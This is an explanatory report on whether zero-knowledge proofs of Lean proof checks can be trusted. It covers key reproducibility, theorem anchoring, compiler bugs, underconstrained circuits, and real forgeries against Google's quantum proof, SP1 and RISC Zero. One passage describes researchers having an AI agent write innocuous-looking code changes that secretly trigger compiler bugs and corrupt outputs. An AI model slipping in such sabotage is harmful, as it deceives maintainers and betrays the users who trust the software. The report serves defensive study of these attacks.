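The draft estimates that Init, Lean's core library of about 52,000 declarations, would take 288 shards and between 37 and 45 hours on one GPU. The official kernel checks Init in 67 seconds, according to the Lean Kernel Arena, so proving the check would take roughly 2,000 to 2,400 times as long as doing it, although on different hardware. Mathlib takes the official kernel about 30 times as long as Init. If proving time grew in the same proportion, an argument for all of Mathlib would take one GPU about seven or eight weeks. Many GPUs could share the work, since most of the shards' arguments can be produced in parallel.

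## Making sure the argument is about the right program and the right theorem

Suppose the stranger sends the mathematician a SNARK made with macroLean, which runs the checker nanoda inside SP1, and the SNARK verifies. Even if the cryptography is flawless, the stranger could have run the wrong program, the outputs could belong to a different theorem, or the stranger could have given the genuine checker a file that made it malfunction.

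### Rebuilding the guest and comparing keys

SP1 derives the verifying key from the compiled guest, so a different program has a different key. If the mathematician uses the key that came with the SNARK, the stranger may have derived it from a program that reads no proof and only outputs the conjecture's `theorem_anchor`. The SNARK would be valid, because that program ran and produced that output. A subtler fraud would use a copy of nanoda with one check deleted.

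The mathematician must therefore get the key independently, by having someone review the guest's source code, compile it, and compute the key from the resulting binary. This works only if the same source always compiles to the same binary. *Compiling Programs*, in Succinct's SP1 documentation, warns that the ordinary build command may not give a reproducible result. For production use, Succinct recommends compiling inside a Docker container, a packaged environment with fixed tool versions, so that the binary is identical on every platform.

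Some projects already ask their users to do this. Succinct's *Reproducible Builds*, a guide for the SP1 Helios guest, tells users to rebuild the guest with a particular container version and compare the key with the one stored in a blockchain contract. Axiom's *Reproducible Builds* says that using OpenVM, another zkVM, securely requires deterministic compilation.

A key can also be genuine but out of date, as Baird points out in *SP1 and zkVMs*, a guide for security auditors. Wang and colleagues built macroLean on a release of nanoda from September 2025, before the repairs of summer 2026. If that release already had the flaw that let nanoda accept the Collatz disproof, a stranger could still wrap the disproof in a SNARK that verifies under macroLean's original key. Recipients therefore need to stop accepting a key once someone finds a soundness bug in its checker. A mathematician who has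 only the SNARK then has to ask the stranger for a new one, instead of updating nanoda and running it again on the full proof file.

### Tying the public values to the theorem

After confirming that the key is right, the mathematician has to connect the outputs to the conjecture. The `input_hash` identifies the exact file that nanoda checked, but this is of little use to someone who has never seen the file. If the stranger later publishes the proof, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it is the same file. The `num_declars` value counts axioms, definitions and theorems together, so it can't reveal an extra axiom. The `theorem_anchor` value is the remaining output that might identify the theorem.

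Wang and colleagues explain that the anchor represents the theorem statement, but they don't specify whether it also covers the definitions that the statement uses. A dishonest file shows why this matters:

```lean
def ReachesOne (n : Nat) : Prop := True

theorem collatz : ∀ n, n > 0 → ReachesOne n :=
  fun _ _ => trivial
```

The theorem looks like the Collatz conjecture, but the definition makes `ReachesOne n` true for every number, so the proof is trivial. If the anchor were a hash of the statement alone, with `ReachesOne` represented only by its name, the mathematician could write the conjecture with the correct definition, compute an anchor that matched the stranger's, and wrongly conclude that someone had proved it.

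Comparator would catch this trick, and so would an anchor that also fixes the definitions behind the statement, as an address in Ix does. With such an anchor, the mathematician can write the conjecture in Lean with `sorry` in place of the proof, export it, and compute the anchor that a SNARK for that conjecture should contain.

A conjecture declared as an axiom is also harder to spot, because a SNARK comes with no axiom report unless the guest outputs one. The guest can instead reject any axiom that isn't on a fixed list. If the list is part of the fixed settings of macroLean's guest, the verifying key covers it, and a reviewer can find it in the source code. If the guest read the list from its input, the stranger could add the conjecture to it.

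The guest must also compute the anchor from the same data that it checks. If it copied the anchor from the host, the stranger could run nanoda on a proof that 1 + 0 = 1 and attach the anchor of the Riemann hypothesis.

These precautions follow a general rule in Baird's guide: a guest should output whatever it cannot validate, and the recipient should check it outside the guest. Baird's example is a guest that confirms an account's data against an Ethereum block. The guest has no internet connection, so it can't check whether the block is part of the blockchain. It must output the block's hash, and the recipient must compare this with the real one. Similarly, a proof checker can't verify that the conjecture it receives is the statement the mathematician has in mind.

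Baird also warns that people can reuse valid arguments in situations their makers did not intend. If a prize goes to whoever sends a valid SNARK, anyone who intercepts the stranger's SNARK could submit it as their own. Including the claimant's name among the guest's public values prevents this, because a thief would need the proof itself to produce a SNARK with a different name.

### Treating the input as hostile

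Even if the key and the anchor are right, the stranger chooses the file that the guest reads. In macroLean, the host supplies that file and runs on the stranger's own computer, so the stranger can bypass the host and write the file by hand.

Lean's .olean files pose a similar danger, where a malformed number led the official kernel to accept a false proof. The stranger's file might refer to an expression that doesn't exist, or contain an object that nanoda's own parser would never create. A guest that used this data without checking it might compare the wrong expressions and accept an invalid step. The mathematician would then have a SNARK with the right key and anchor for a theorem that nobody had proved.

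Baird advises writing guest programs to crash on invalid input, because whoever runs the prover then can't produce an argument for the output they wanted. He also recommends turning on Rust's overflow checks, which are normally off in optimised builds. Without them, a sum that is too large can wrap round to a small number without stopping the program. Even with the checks on, converting a large number to a smaller type can silently discard part of it.

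*ZeroOS* (2025), a paper about an operating-system library for guests, applies the same requirement to all code that runs inside the zkVM, including language runtimes and standard libraries. A malicious prover must not be able to make any of it violate the guest's safety rules. A reviewer who reads only the type checker may therefore miss the code that the prover attacks.

But every extra check adds instructions to prove. Wang and colleagues moved nanoda's parser out of the guest to avoid proving its instructions. A similar attempt to save instructions seems to have contributed to the best-known failure of a guest so far.

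### Google's secret circuit and the forged improvement

In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues at Google and other institutions published new estimates of how large a quantum computer would have to be to break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin. Their paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, announced two designs. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are set. These gates take a lot of resources to run on real hardware, so researchers count them to measure how demanding a computation is.

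The team did not want to give attackers the circuits, the lists of operations a quantum computer would carry out, but they feared that estimates without evidence could damage public confidence in cryptocurrencies. They therefore used SP1 to produce a zero-knowledge argument that they had such circuits. They also consulted the US government, according to Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*.

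The argument covered only one part of the attack, a circuit that adds two points on an elliptic curve. The guest was a simulator written in Rust, and the secret circuit was its private input. Ordinary computers can't simulate most large quantum circuits, but Google's belonged to a restricted class that they can simulate efficiently. The guest did the following:

1. It hashed the circuit and output the hash, together with the claimed limits on gates and qubits.
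2. It used the circuit's own bytes to generate 9,024 pseudorandom test inputs.
3. It simulated the circuit on each input and checked the result.
4. It counted the resources used and stopped if they exceeded the claimed limits.

Because the tests depended on the circuit, the team could not pick convenient inputs. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1 per cent of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with probability at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. The full attack can tolerate an error rate of 1 per cent, so the tests didn't need to show that the circuit was always right.

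The published totals come from a further calculation outside the argument. The attack uses the circuit 28 times, and each use requires another 196,608 Toffoli gates to look up values in tables. For the design with fewer qubits, this gives

```
28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) = 81,105,024
```

The calculated number of Toffoli gates is within the announced limit of 90 million. A reader who accepted the SNARK still had to check this calculation and confirm that adding points was the right task to test.

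About two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* presented an argument with better figures in every category:

| Claimed upper limit for adding two points | Google, fewer gates | Google, fewer qubits | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |

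Trail of Bits had not discovered a better quantum algorithm. Its researcher had written a circuit that exploited two flaws in Google's guest.

The first flaw was in how the guest read the circuit. It converted the private bytes into a list of operations using a library function that assumes its input is valid. Each operation included a number for its type, but the guest never checked that the number matched one of the 18 valid types. The simulator used this number twice, first to decide which gate counter to increase and then to decide which operation to carry out. In the compiled program, certain invalid numbers made the simulator skip the counting but still carry out an operation, so a circuit could use Toffoli gates without the guest counting them.

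The researcher found this by examining the compiled binary that Google had supplied. Rust normally prevents such errors, but the programmers had used an "unsafe" block, which disables some of its protections. Trail of Bits presumed that they did this so that producing the argument would take less computation. The researcher had first tried to exploit another memory fault, which might have worked on a 32-bit machine, but a colleague noticed that Google was using the 64-bit version of SP1. An auditor who read only the source code could have seen that the input was unchecked but would have had trouble predicting the result.

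The second flaw was in the simulator's logic. Operations in a quantum circuit must be reversible, so a circuit can't erase a qubit. The simulator didn't require a Toffoli gate's inputs and output to be different qubits. If they were all the same qubit, the gate always set it to zero. The researcher could therefore erase qubits and build ordinary logic gates that no quantum circuit could contain.

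Even with both flaws, forging an improvement took some work, because the circuit still had to add points correctly on all 9,024 tests. An early version needed 1,288 qubits, 113 more than Google's smaller design. The researcher reduced this to 1,164 by adapting a known method for storing several numbers in the same space as they shrink and grow. The final circuit contained 5,980,691 Toffoli gates, more than twice as many as either of Google's, but the guest's reported count was zero.

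The cryptography worked correctly. SP1 proved that Google's guest had run on some input and produced the stated output. The forged SNARK verified under the same key as the original ones. According to *quantum zk proof poc*, the repository for the forgery, Google's verifier could use a supplied key, compute the key from a supplied binary, or rebuild the binary from source. None of these options would have helped, because they would all have led to the same flawed program.

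A count of zero Toffoli gates would have made any specialist suspicious. But the researcher could have claimed any limit, and a claim of two million would have looked like an ordinary advance. Readers who could see the circuit would have found operations of impossible types and gates that used one qubit as both input and output. They could also have run the circuit in a different simulator. The zero-knowledge property hid the circuit, which made the forgery, in the firm's words, "cryptographically indistinguishable" from a real improvement.

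Google fixed the guest before Trail of Bits published its account. Babbush and colleagues added a note to their revised paper acknowledging that the original software allowed an exploit against the proof's soundness. The fixed guest has a new verifying key, and the team produced new SNARKs for its two circuits. According to Trail of Bits, the flaws did not affect Google's scientific claims, but readers could not confirm this from the original SNARKs because someone without the claimed circuits could have produced them.

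Better evidence arrived about two months after Google's announcement, when André Schrottenloher of Inria, a French research institute, published a construction that other researchers could examine directly. It used the same key ideas as Google's circuits, with similar costs and slightly fewer Toffoli gates. *PQC*, a forum post (Karetnikov, 2026), quotes a message congratulating Schrottenloher on being the first to match the circuits. Craig Gidney, one of the Google authors, later wrote on his blog that the team had not expected the proofs "to survive the year", because techniques that improve one quantum circuit tend to improve others.

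Trail of Bits credited the discovery of the flaws to Google's openness about the simulator. Google had published the guest's source code and thorough instructions, and the researcher could not have found and demonstrated the flaws without them. A recipient should therefore be wary of a guest whose source code is secret, even if there are good reasons to keep its input secret.

A similar forgery would probably be harder to notice in a wrapped kernel run, because a proof checker reports only that it accepted. Google's guest reported numbers that a specialist could judge, and a count of zero could raise doubts. The mathematician would see the right key and the right anchor, but no such number.

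Wang and colleagues cite the case as a warning about bugs in µLean's checker. For macroLean, they consider a sender who passes off a proof of one theorem as a proof of another, or who alters nanoda or SP1. They don't discuss sending a malformed file to an unaltered guest, which is how Trail of Bits succeeded. Since macroLean also reads a binary file prepared by an untrusted host, a reviewer of its guest should probably first examine how it handles malformed files.

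### When the compiler changes the program

A reviewer who reads only the guest's source code can approve a faulty guest, because the compiler can translate correct source into an incorrect binary (a miscompilation). Comparing keys won't reveal the error if everyone uses the same compiler, since they will all produce the same incorrect binary and the same key.

In November 2026, Tan and colleagues published the first empirical study of this danger for zkVMs. They collected 88 known miscompilation bugs that a Rust program could trigger, 28 from the Rust compiler's public bug list and 60 from LLVM, which Rust uses to optimise programs and generate machine code. For each bug, they built two compilers that differed only in whether they contained the fix.

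They first tested programs written to trigger the bugs. On SP1, 48 of the 88 bugs made the guest output a wrong result, and 46 did on Jolt, another zkVM. Bugs that had no effect often required features that these zkVMs lack, such as certain processor instructions. They ran the guests without generating arguments, because that would have taken a lot of computation. This doesn't weaken the result much, because a zkVM proves whatever output the run produced.

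They then tested 13 existing guests from 10 popular projects, each with the 48 bugs that had worked on SP1. Of the 624 combinations, 552 could be built. In 447 of those, the faulty and repaired compilers produced identical binaries, so the bug could not affect the guest on any input. In another 9, the binaries differed only in layout. In the remaining 96, the code differed, but both versions gave the same output on every input they tried. Known compiler bugs therefore seem unlikely to break an existing guest by accident.

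Finally, the team considered an attacker who contributes code to a guest. An AI agent received 20 SP1 projects and tried to write small changes that looked like ordinary improvements, left the meaning of the source code unchanged, and triggered a known compiler bug. Each attempt paired one project with one bug. The agent succeeded in 12 of 366 attempts, across 11 of the projects. The median cost was about $40 per project.

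In four of the 12 successes, the guest output a wrong result. One was an image editor that proves which edits someone has made to a signed photograph. After the change, there could be a valid argument that the user had darkened the photograph when the pixels were unaltered. Another was an Ethereum client that rejected a valid block. In the other eight, the guest failed on a valid input, which could stop a service from working but not prove anything false. One of these eight was in zkp_ecc, apparently Google's circuit simulator, since the forgery's repository uses the same name for that guest.

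The success rate of about 3 per cent is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. The agent spent only a few hours on each project and used only public bugs. A real attacker might know of an unpublished bug and could spend months gaining the maintainers' trust. On the other hand, Tan and colleagues did not submit the changes to the projects, so they could not measure how many of them maintainers would have accepted. They rejected one further success because its code looked too contrived.

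Nanoda was not one of the 13 guests, but the results suggest that an accidental miscompilation is improbable for a kernel compiled for a zkVM. The 96 pairs with different code are less reassuring for a kernel than for most programs, because the team tried between 1 and 83 inputs per guest, all typical of normal use. A hostile sender can search for the one input that exposes a difference, which could be a strange proof that no honest author would write.

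A compiler error in a kernel would be dangerous only if it made the kernel accept an invalid proof. An error that made the kernel miss a valid equality would be inconvenient but safe, because the kernel would reject a good proof. But if the error removed a test, such as the one that stops users from extracting data from proofs, the kernel could accept a proof of False. One of the compiler bugs in the study turned a comparison from true to false, which would be enough to disable such a test.

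A deliberate attack would probably start with a speed improvement, which maintainers have a strong reason to welcome because proving takes so much computation. The attacker could also target a library that the kernel uses. A formal proof that the kernel's source code is correct would not prevent the attack, because the source would still be correct after the change.

Someone with the proof file can guard against a faulty compiler by running checkers built with different compilers. The recipient of a SNARK, however, depends on the one checker binary that the prover ran, and can at most ask the prover for a second SNARK made with a checker built by another compiler.

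### Reducing the trust in the compiler

Turning off the compiler's optimisations would avoid many of these bugs, but guests would then execute far more instructions, and proving would take too much computation. Tan and colleagues instead recommend that zkVM developers track known miscompilations, add the fixes to the compilers they distribute, and publish a list of the bugs that remain. The compiler supplied with version 4 of SP1, for example, still had the bug behind the false photograph.

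Maintainers of a guest can also build each proposed change with both their usual compiler and one that contains recent fixes. Since most fixes leave a guest's binary unchanged, the two binaries will rarely differ, and any difference is worth investigating. For a Lean kernel, they could run both binaries on the Lean Kernel Arena's invalid proofs. This would catch many accidental errors, but an attacker can choose a case that the tests don't cover.

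A compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness would remove the problem more thoroughly, but nobody has built one for Rust, which still lacks a complete formal definition. Such a compiler would also have to optimise nearly as well as LLVM and handle the many libraries that guests use. Translation validation, a more modest approach, checks that one binary matches its source code, without proving that the compiler is always right. This suits a proof checker in a zkVM because developers rarely need to rebuild the checker and many recipients can rely on the same binary.

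Kolozyan and colleagues observe that developers can also remove the compiler from the trusted computing base by verifying the guest at the level of processor instructions. The experimental project *evm.asm* takes this approach for guests that process Ethereum transactions. Its developers write programs directly as RISC-V instructions and use Lean to prove what those instructions do.

One of their examples computes the bitwise AND of two 256-bit numbers. The processor handles 64 bits at a time, so the 17-instruction program splits each number into four parts. The theorem states that if the memory initially holds a and b in the right places, then within 17 steps it will hold their AND where b was. Lean's kernel checks the proof down to the effect of each instruction. The limit on the number of steps also shows in advance how much work the prover will have to do.

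The proof depends on an accurate description of the processor, so the developers are proving that their description agrees with an official formal model of RISC-V. They still warn against using the project for anything of value. Much of the code for validating whole Ethereum blocks has tests but no proofs, and the developers are reconsidering the entire approach because of Pancake, a language with a formally verified compiler. With Pancake, they could write less by hand without having to trust an unverified compiler.

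A Lean kernel in verified assembly is unlikely soon, since even a simple operation on two numbers takes a fair amount of proof. The developers would also need a precise theorem to prove about the kernel, such as con-leche's guarantee that it never accepts a contradiction. But the proof would be public and about a fixed program, so recipients could check it in full with several independent kernels. They would need to do so only once per version of the guest, however many secret proofs strangers later wrapped with it.

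## Whether the circuit and the verifier enforce what they should

A correct guest, correctly compiled, protects the mathematician only if the zkVM's circuit rejects fabricated runs. If the circuit is missing one equation, the stranger may be able to produce a SNARK for a proof that nanoda rejected or never read. The verifying key would still be right, because the stranger would not have changed nanoda. A bug in the verifier's code can have the same effect.

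### How a processor's rules become equations

The equations in a circuit use arithmetic over a finite field. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with results that wrap round at p. Engineers have to express every rule of the processor through addition and multiplication in this field. Kolozyan and colleagues explain that even a comparison between two numbers has to be re-encoded this way.

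Adding two 32-bit registers is already awkward, because registers wrap round at 2³² and the field wraps round at p. If p is much larger than 2³³, a circuit can relate the inputs a and b to the result c like this:

```
a + b = c + 2³² · k
k · (k − 1) = 0
```

Here k is the carry, which the lower equation forces to be 0 or 1. The circuit must also require c to be below 2³². Otherwise, a prover adding 3 and 1 could set k to 1 and claim the result 4 − 2³², which is a very large number in the field. The circuit can enforce this limit by splitting c into four bytes and checking that each is between 0 and 255 with a lookup argument, which shows that a value appears in a given table.

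A zkVM has separate groups of equations, called chips, for different kinds of instruction, and lookups connect the chips. In a simplified example from *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs*, one table holds the program, another holds the processor's state at each step, and a third holds additions. One lookup requires every executed instruction to appear in the program table, and another requires every sum the processor uses to appear in the addition table. If the equations don't force each sum to be correct for its two inputs, a trace in which 3 + 1 = 7 can pass.

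### A zero test with an equation missing

A kernel constantly has to decide whether two things are the same. A circuit can do this by subtracting one number from the other and testing whether the difference x is zero. The prover supplies a helper value h, and the answer z should be 1 if x is zero and 0 otherwise:

```
z = 1 − x · h
x · z = 0
```

Suppose p is 7. The table shows two honest runs and one attempt to cheat.

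| Run | x | h | z | Is z = 1 − x · h? | Is x · z = 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, x is zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Honest, x is not zero | 3 | 5 | 0 | Yes, because 3 · 5 = 15, which is 1 modulo 7 | Yes |
| Cheating | 3 | 0 | 1 | Yes | No, because 3 · 1 = 3 |

If the engineers forget the equation x · z = 0, the circuit accepts that 3 is zero. A circuit with a gap like this is called underconstrained. In a wrapped kernel run, the stranger could use such a gap to make two different types count as equal at one well-chosen step, and the kernel would then accept an invalid proof.

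Real omissions can be just as small. Cantina's *Aztec*, a security review of the Barretenberg proof system, describes a function that created an array of "bytes" without limiting each one to eight bits, so a prover could use a "byte" of 256. The number 256 could then be represented in two ways, as the usual bytes 0 and 1 (lowest first) or as the invalid pair 256 and 0. Any code that assumed each number had only one representation could go wrong. The reviewers rated the fault critical, and Aztec Labs, which develops Barretenberg, fixed it.

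### Why ordinary tests don't reveal the gap

An honest prover testing whether 3 is zero supplies 5 as the helper value. Both equations then hold, and deleting one doesn't affect the other. Removing an equation can never make an honest run fail, so a developer could test the faulty circuit on millions of programs and see the right answer every time. By contrast, the developer would notice an equation that is too strict as soon as an honest run violated it.

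Underconstrained circuits can therefore stay in use for a long time. Kolozyan and colleagues cite a flaw in Orchard, a part of the cryptocurrency Zcash that hides the details of payments. The flaw went unnoticed for years and could have let an attacker counterfeit coins in Zcash's largest private pool. A tester has to behave like a dishonest prover to find such a flaw, or reason about the equations directly.

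### Forged memory in RISC Zero

*Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* mentions an underconstrained bug in the zkVM RISC Zero that earned a $50,000 bounty. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* describes how a memory-related soundness bug in RISC Zero 2.0.0 worked.

When a program reads from memory, it should get the value last written at that address. Equations that compare neighbouring rows of the trace can't enforce this, because the write may have happened millions of steps earlier. A zkVM can use a permutation argument, which shows that two lists contain the same entries, possibly in a different order. If the program's reads can be matched one by one with its writes, the reads must be correct.

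In RISC Zero, a malicious prover could add entries that cancelled out, so the lists still balanced even though the program had read a value the prover had chosen. This bug would seriously undermine a wrapped kernel run, because a type checker keeps its expressions, environment and intermediate results in memory. Arguzz, a fuzzer (a program that tries large numbers of generated tests), found the bug, and the developers fixed it in version 3.0.5.

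### SP1's unfinished runs

In 2025, the engineering firm LambdaClass, working with 3MI Labs and Aligned, disclosed two flaws in SP1, the zkVM that macroLean later relied on. Together, the flaws let a prover attach any outputs to any guest program.

SP1 splits a long run into shards, produces an argument for each, and then combines the arguments. One flaw was that SP1 fixed the hash of the guest's public values only when the guest's main function returned. If the run stopped earlier, no equation constrained the hash, and the prover could replace it with the hash of anything.

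Such a run should also have failed because it was incomplete. In a finished run, the position of the next instruction is zero, and most of the circuits that combine shards checked this. The circuit for the first round of combining did not check it, even when the prover had set a flag marking the run as complete.

The researchers stopped a guest at the start of its main function, wrote in the outputs they wanted, threw away the second of the two shards, and set the flag on the first. SP1's unmodified verifier accepted the result. In one demonstration, a program that tests for primes appeared to find that 42 is prime. In another, they produced a false proof that they knew the secret key to the Bitcoin address that received the first block reward.

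They didn't change either guest, so rebuilding the guests and comparing keys would not have revealed a problem. A stranger could have used the same method with nanoda and the anchor of the Riemann hypothesis, without nanoda checking any declarations.

The later rounds of combining did check the position, so nobody could have compressed this forgery into a SNARK of a few kilobytes. But SP1's verification software accepted either form, and the sender chose which to send. A recipient who accepted only the small SNARK would have been safe from this forgery, but probably wouldn't have known why the choice mattered.

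LambdaClass blames the complexity of SP1's code, where different files applied different sets of checks to what should have been the same condition. The facts support this, since the missing check was present almost everywhere else.

### Faults in the proof system and around it

A verifier can accept a false claim even when the circuit is correct. Sheoran and Wik (2026), in *Unverified evaluations in Dusk’s PLONK*, describe such a fault in the software behind Dusk, a blockchain with private payments. In a system like PlonK, the prover commits to several polynomials and then reports their values at a random point. The verifier must check that each reported value comes from the committed polynomial. Dusk's verifier skipped this check for four of the polynomials, so a prover could make up values that satisfied the final equation, whatever the circuit required. Anyone who knew this could have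 created coins from nothing in a currency worth about $60 million. MacroLean's small SNARK also uses PlonK, though in a different implementation.

On 24 September 2026, an attacker emptied the bridge that linked Payy, a payments network, to Ethereum. White's *Payy Network bridge fully drained of $1.8 million* records that the company ruled out a stolen key but did not at first give a cause. Tan and colleagues, who put the loss at around $1.9 million, later explained that the attacker had forged a withdrawal. Payy had written its circuit correctly, but the Noir/Barretenberg proof system underneath it had a bug, which reviewing the circuit would not have revealed. The repair in Aztec's public code is labelled as a fix to the "small subgroup ipa". IPA usually stands for inner-product argument, a sub-protocol that shows that a sum of products of committed values has the claimed total.

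The connection between an argument and the software that acts on it can fail too. In June 2026, an attacker took roughly $2.1 million from Aztec Connect, a service that Aztec Labs had retired. According to BlockSec, a blockchain security firm, the circuit correctly checked the number of transactions in a batch against the transactions themselves, but this number was not among the public values. The contract on the blockchain read its own copy from unverified data, so the argument could cover one list of transactions while the contract paid out on another.

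Days later, an attacker took about $2 million more from a separate Aztec product dating from 2021. Rekt's *Aztec Bridge* attributes both thefts to the same class of fault. A mathematician can replace a faulty verifier, but nobody could repair this contract, because its developers had made it unchangeable and, as The Block's *Aztec investigates $2 million exploit of deprecated payments product* (2026) reports, held no administrative keys.

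### What the bug counts show

Kolozyan and colleagues collected 70 serious bugs from audits and public disclosures, all in circuits written by hand in the Circom language. They built on a collection from a 2024 survey, which had only 29 Circom bugs. They ran six automatic tools on each faulty piece of code in isolation. For the 56 bugs whose original projects still compiled, they also ran the tools on the whole project.

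| Cause of the bug | Found in isolation | Found in the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Missing constraints on inputs | 10 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| Program logic wrongly translated into constraints | 9 of 18 | 3 of 13 |
| Unsafe reuse of an existing circuit | 4 of 10 | 2 of 7 |
| Value assigned but never constrained | 6 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Faulty circuit design | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Mistakes about field arithmetic | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
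| Wrong implementation of a specification | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Other programming errors | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| All | 32 of 70 | 11 of 56 |

The tools were best at finding bugs where a value was left unconstrained, as in the zero test, and worst at finding those that require knowing what the circuit is for. They missed four out of five known bugs in large projects, which suggests that a clean report from an automatic tool is weak evidence that a large project is free of bugs. The counts don't show how many bugs remain undiscovered, and they come from circuits written in Circom, so they may not carry over to zkVMs.

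Kolozyan and colleagues also surveyed 48 developers and auditors. Of these, 72 per cent said underconstrained circuits were hard to find by hand, but 70 per cent thought existing tools covered them adequately. Sixty per cent said faults in the proof system itself, like those at Dusk and Payy, were hard to find, and only 15 per cent were satisfied with the tools for them.

AI models can already find many of these bugs. In August 2026, zkSecurity released a set of instructions for AI coding agents. Agents using them found up to 66 of the 70 bugs when pointed at the faulty circuits, and up to 40 of the 56 when searching whole projects. These bugs were public, so some may have been in the models' training data. But *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports that zkSecurity's AI auditor also found a previously unknown critical bug in a library for guest programs of the zkVM OpenVM.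 Attackers can use the same models to look for bugs, as they can with Lean's kernel.

### Looking for disagreements between zkVMs

zkSecurity's zkvmBlast searches for bugs by differential fuzzing. It runs the same program on several zkVMs and on Spike, a reference simulator of a RISC-V processor, and reports any disagreement. The programs include randomly generated Rust code, whole Ethereum blocks, and short sequences of instructions that test obscure corners of the RISC-V standard.

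This found seven new bugs in SP1, OpenVM and Pico. None of them let a prover convince a verifier of something false. In three cases, a zkVM could not produce an argument for a valid program. For example, RISC-V has a register that always holds zero and ignores anything written to it. If a program added 7 and 3 and wrote the result to that register, SP1 required the register to hold both 10 and 0, so no trace could satisfy the equations. In the other four cases, the zkVM executed an instruction wrongly, but the run then failed at the proving or verification stage.

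Such a bug would be a nuisance for the stranger, because an honest proof might be impossible to wrap, but it poses no danger to the mathematician. It is more serious for a blockchain that needs an argument for every block, since one unprovable block could halt the chain.

This list contains no soundness bugs, as one would expect from comparing honest runs. zkSecurity therefore added simulated cheating by the prover. While the prover builds the trace, the tool changes one value, such as the result of an addition or a value read from memory, and leaves the equations unchanged. It then gives the finished argument to an unmodified verifier. If the verifier accepts and the public values have changed, the circuit has a gap.

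zkSecurity has tried this on SP1, OpenVM and RISC Zero. The method rediscovered the RISC Zero memory bug, which confirms that it can find a real flaw, but zkSecurity reports no new soundness bug from it so far. That is mildly reassuring. Each attempt tests only one small lie, though, and the forgery against SP1 needed several coordinated changes.

### Counting the traces that satisfy the equations

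*Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* presents ZEBRA, a tool that tests zkVMs without having to guess how a prover might cheat. For a fixed program and input, a correct circuit should accept exactly one trace. If it accepts none, it is too strict, and if it accepts two or more, it is underconstrained.

A prover can complicate the count by adding blank rows to a table or listing the same events in a different order. ZEBRA first converts all such variants to a standard form. Its developers proved in Lean that this conversion never merges two different executions, because merging them could hide a bug.

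The field is too large for ZEBRA to try every value, so it works with ranges. In the example of 3 + 1, the result can at first be anything from 0 to p − 1. If the circuit is correct, the equations narrow this range to 4. In the faulty circuit, both 4 and 7 remain possible, and ZEBRA prints the two traces as evidence. When the equations don't narrow a range enough, the tool splits it, examines each part, and discards any that can't contain a solution. This is the branch-and-bound method of the title. It is practical because each equation in a zkVM involves only a few of the table's columns.

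ZEBRA was tested on five zkVMs (Pico, SP1, Sphinx, Valida and Ziren) and found 11 new vulnerabilities that a leading fuzzer missed. Some let a prover hijack the order in which a program's instructions run, and others let a prover forge an argument. The zkVMs' developers had confirmed six and fixed three by publication.

If ZEBRA finds no second trace, it can certify that none exists, but only for the program and the range of inputs it examined. A kernel checking a long proof is far beyond that range. Even if only one trace exists, it may be the wrong one. A circuit that subtracted where it should add would also have exactly one solution, although honest tests would fail. ZEBRA also doesn't cover the compiler, the prover's and verifier's code, or the cryptography, so it would not have found the faults at Dusk or Payy.

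### Proving that a circuit is correct

A formal proof can cover every possible trace at once. For the zero test, one would prove this:

```
if  z = 1 − x·h  and  x·z = 0,
then  z = 1 when x = 0,  and  z = 0 when x ≠ 0
```

If x is 0, the first equation gives z = 1. If x is not 0, dividing x · z = 0 by x gives z = 0. This holds for any h the prover chooses. Without the equation x · z = 0, the case where x is not 0 could not be proved, so the person writing the proof would discover the gap.

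Engineers have proved theorems of this form about the chips of several zkVMs. Each theorem states that if a trace satisfies a chip's equations, the instruction had the effect that RISC-V prescribes. These projects differ in how much they prove and what they assume.

| Effort | What it establishes | What it leaves assumed |
|---|---|---|
| SP1 Hypercube, by Succinct and Nethermind, in Lean | Equations for 64-bit RISC-V instructions allow only correct executions | The tool that exported the equations, the processor model, the proof system and the verifier |
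| OpenVM, in Lean | Equations for 32-bit RISC-V instructions allow only correct executions | The same, and explicitly the lookups that tie the chips together |
| RISC Zero, with the automatic tool Picus | The circuits checked allow only one output for each input | The translation into the tool's format, the solver, and that this output is the right one |
| ZKsync Era's verifier, by Nethermind, in EasyCrypt | The verifier on the blockchain matches its specification | That the specification itself accepts only true claims |

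SP1 Hypercube is a newer version of the zkVM that LambdaClass attacked. To verify it, the engineers extracted its equations into Lean with a tool that intercepts the code that builds the circuit. This keeps the proofs close to the real system, but if the tool dropped or altered an equation, the theorem would be about a different circuit. The proofs also need a formal description of RISC-V. Kolozyan and colleagues report that such efforts are converging on a model written in the Sail language, and a mistake in that model would carry over to the theorem.

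These proofs don't show that every correct execution has an argument. After engineers had verified SP1 Hypercube, people found that it could not prove certain valid jumps to odd-numbered addresses. The theorem was still true because it only excluded false results, which is what matters to a mathematician deciding whether to believe the stranger.

The assumption about lookups matters more. OpenVM's proofs assume that when one chip refers to a row of another, that row exists. The RISC Zero memory bug was in a similar mechanism, a permutation argument that should have tied reads to writes, so a proof that every instruction was correct would not have caught it. Such a proof would also have missed the SP1 flaws of 2025, one of which was in the circuit that combines shards.

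RISC Zero's developers chose a weaker property that a computer can check without human help. The tool Picus looks for two different outputs that satisfy the equations for the same input, as most underconstrained circuits allow. It runs automatically during development, so a change that reopens a gap should fail the check. Proofs written with a proof assistant are harder to keep current. Some zkVMs have several releases a year, and several published verification efforts cover code that developers have since replaced. A recipient should therefore find out which version the proofs cover and whether the stranger used it.

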